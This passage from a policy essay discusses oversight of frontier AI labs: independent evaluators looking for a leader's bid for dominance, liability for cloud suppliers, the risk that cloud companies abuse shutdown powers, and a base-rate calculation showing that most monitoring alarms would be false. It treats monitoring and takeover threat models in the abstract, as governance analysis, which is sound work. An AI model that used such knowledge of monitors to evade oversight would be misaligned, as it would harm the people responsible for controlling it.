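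Evaluators would find a leader's private project only if their job included looking for one. Most concern about advanced models is about accidents and customer misuse, and a team testing for those might never check whom the model serves inside the company. The evaluators would also need protection from dismissal by the person they were investigating, which a voluntary arrangement can't guarantee, and they would need to report to someone who could act within days. A contract clause could give suppliers the evaluators' findings and the right to halt new computing capacity in response.

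Liability could make suppliers more willing to use that right. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that obeying AI laws should not protect developers from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability can't ensure safety on its own. Lawmakers could extend the idea to a cloud company that ignored an evaluator's warning and kept supplying the lab. It could then lose more than its investment, so it would gain less by waiting to see who won.

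### More power for the cloud companies

Giving backers stronger powers could move the danger from the labs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Cen and colleagues warn that companies at the top of the supply chain can set prices and indirectly control risks for everyone below them. A cloud company with a broad right to stop a lab's dangerous work could use that right to weaken a rival, or to demand a larger stake in exchange for leaving the lab alone.

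Honest suppliers would make mistakes as well. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a given lab's leader is making a bid for dominance. A monitoring system detects 80% of real bids and wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of other years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

About six out of seven alarms would be false. If each alarm led to an immediate shutdown, hospitals and banks that relied on the lab would repeatedly lose service for no reason, and the lab's competitors would gain. An alarm this unreliable justifies a closer look by evaluators, but not a shutdown by the supplier.

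The objection is therefore strong against giving suppliers more discretion but weaker against giving them narrow duties. A cloud company that must report certain facts and carry out a lawful order gains little power over its rivals. The power goes to whoever gives the order, and governments can misuse it too. The administration that shut down Fable 5 had already punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Lawmakers could require an independent evaluator's finding before the government orders a shutdown, and let a judge review the order within days. This process would take longer than the one day in which Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5, but far less time than an ordinary contract dispute.
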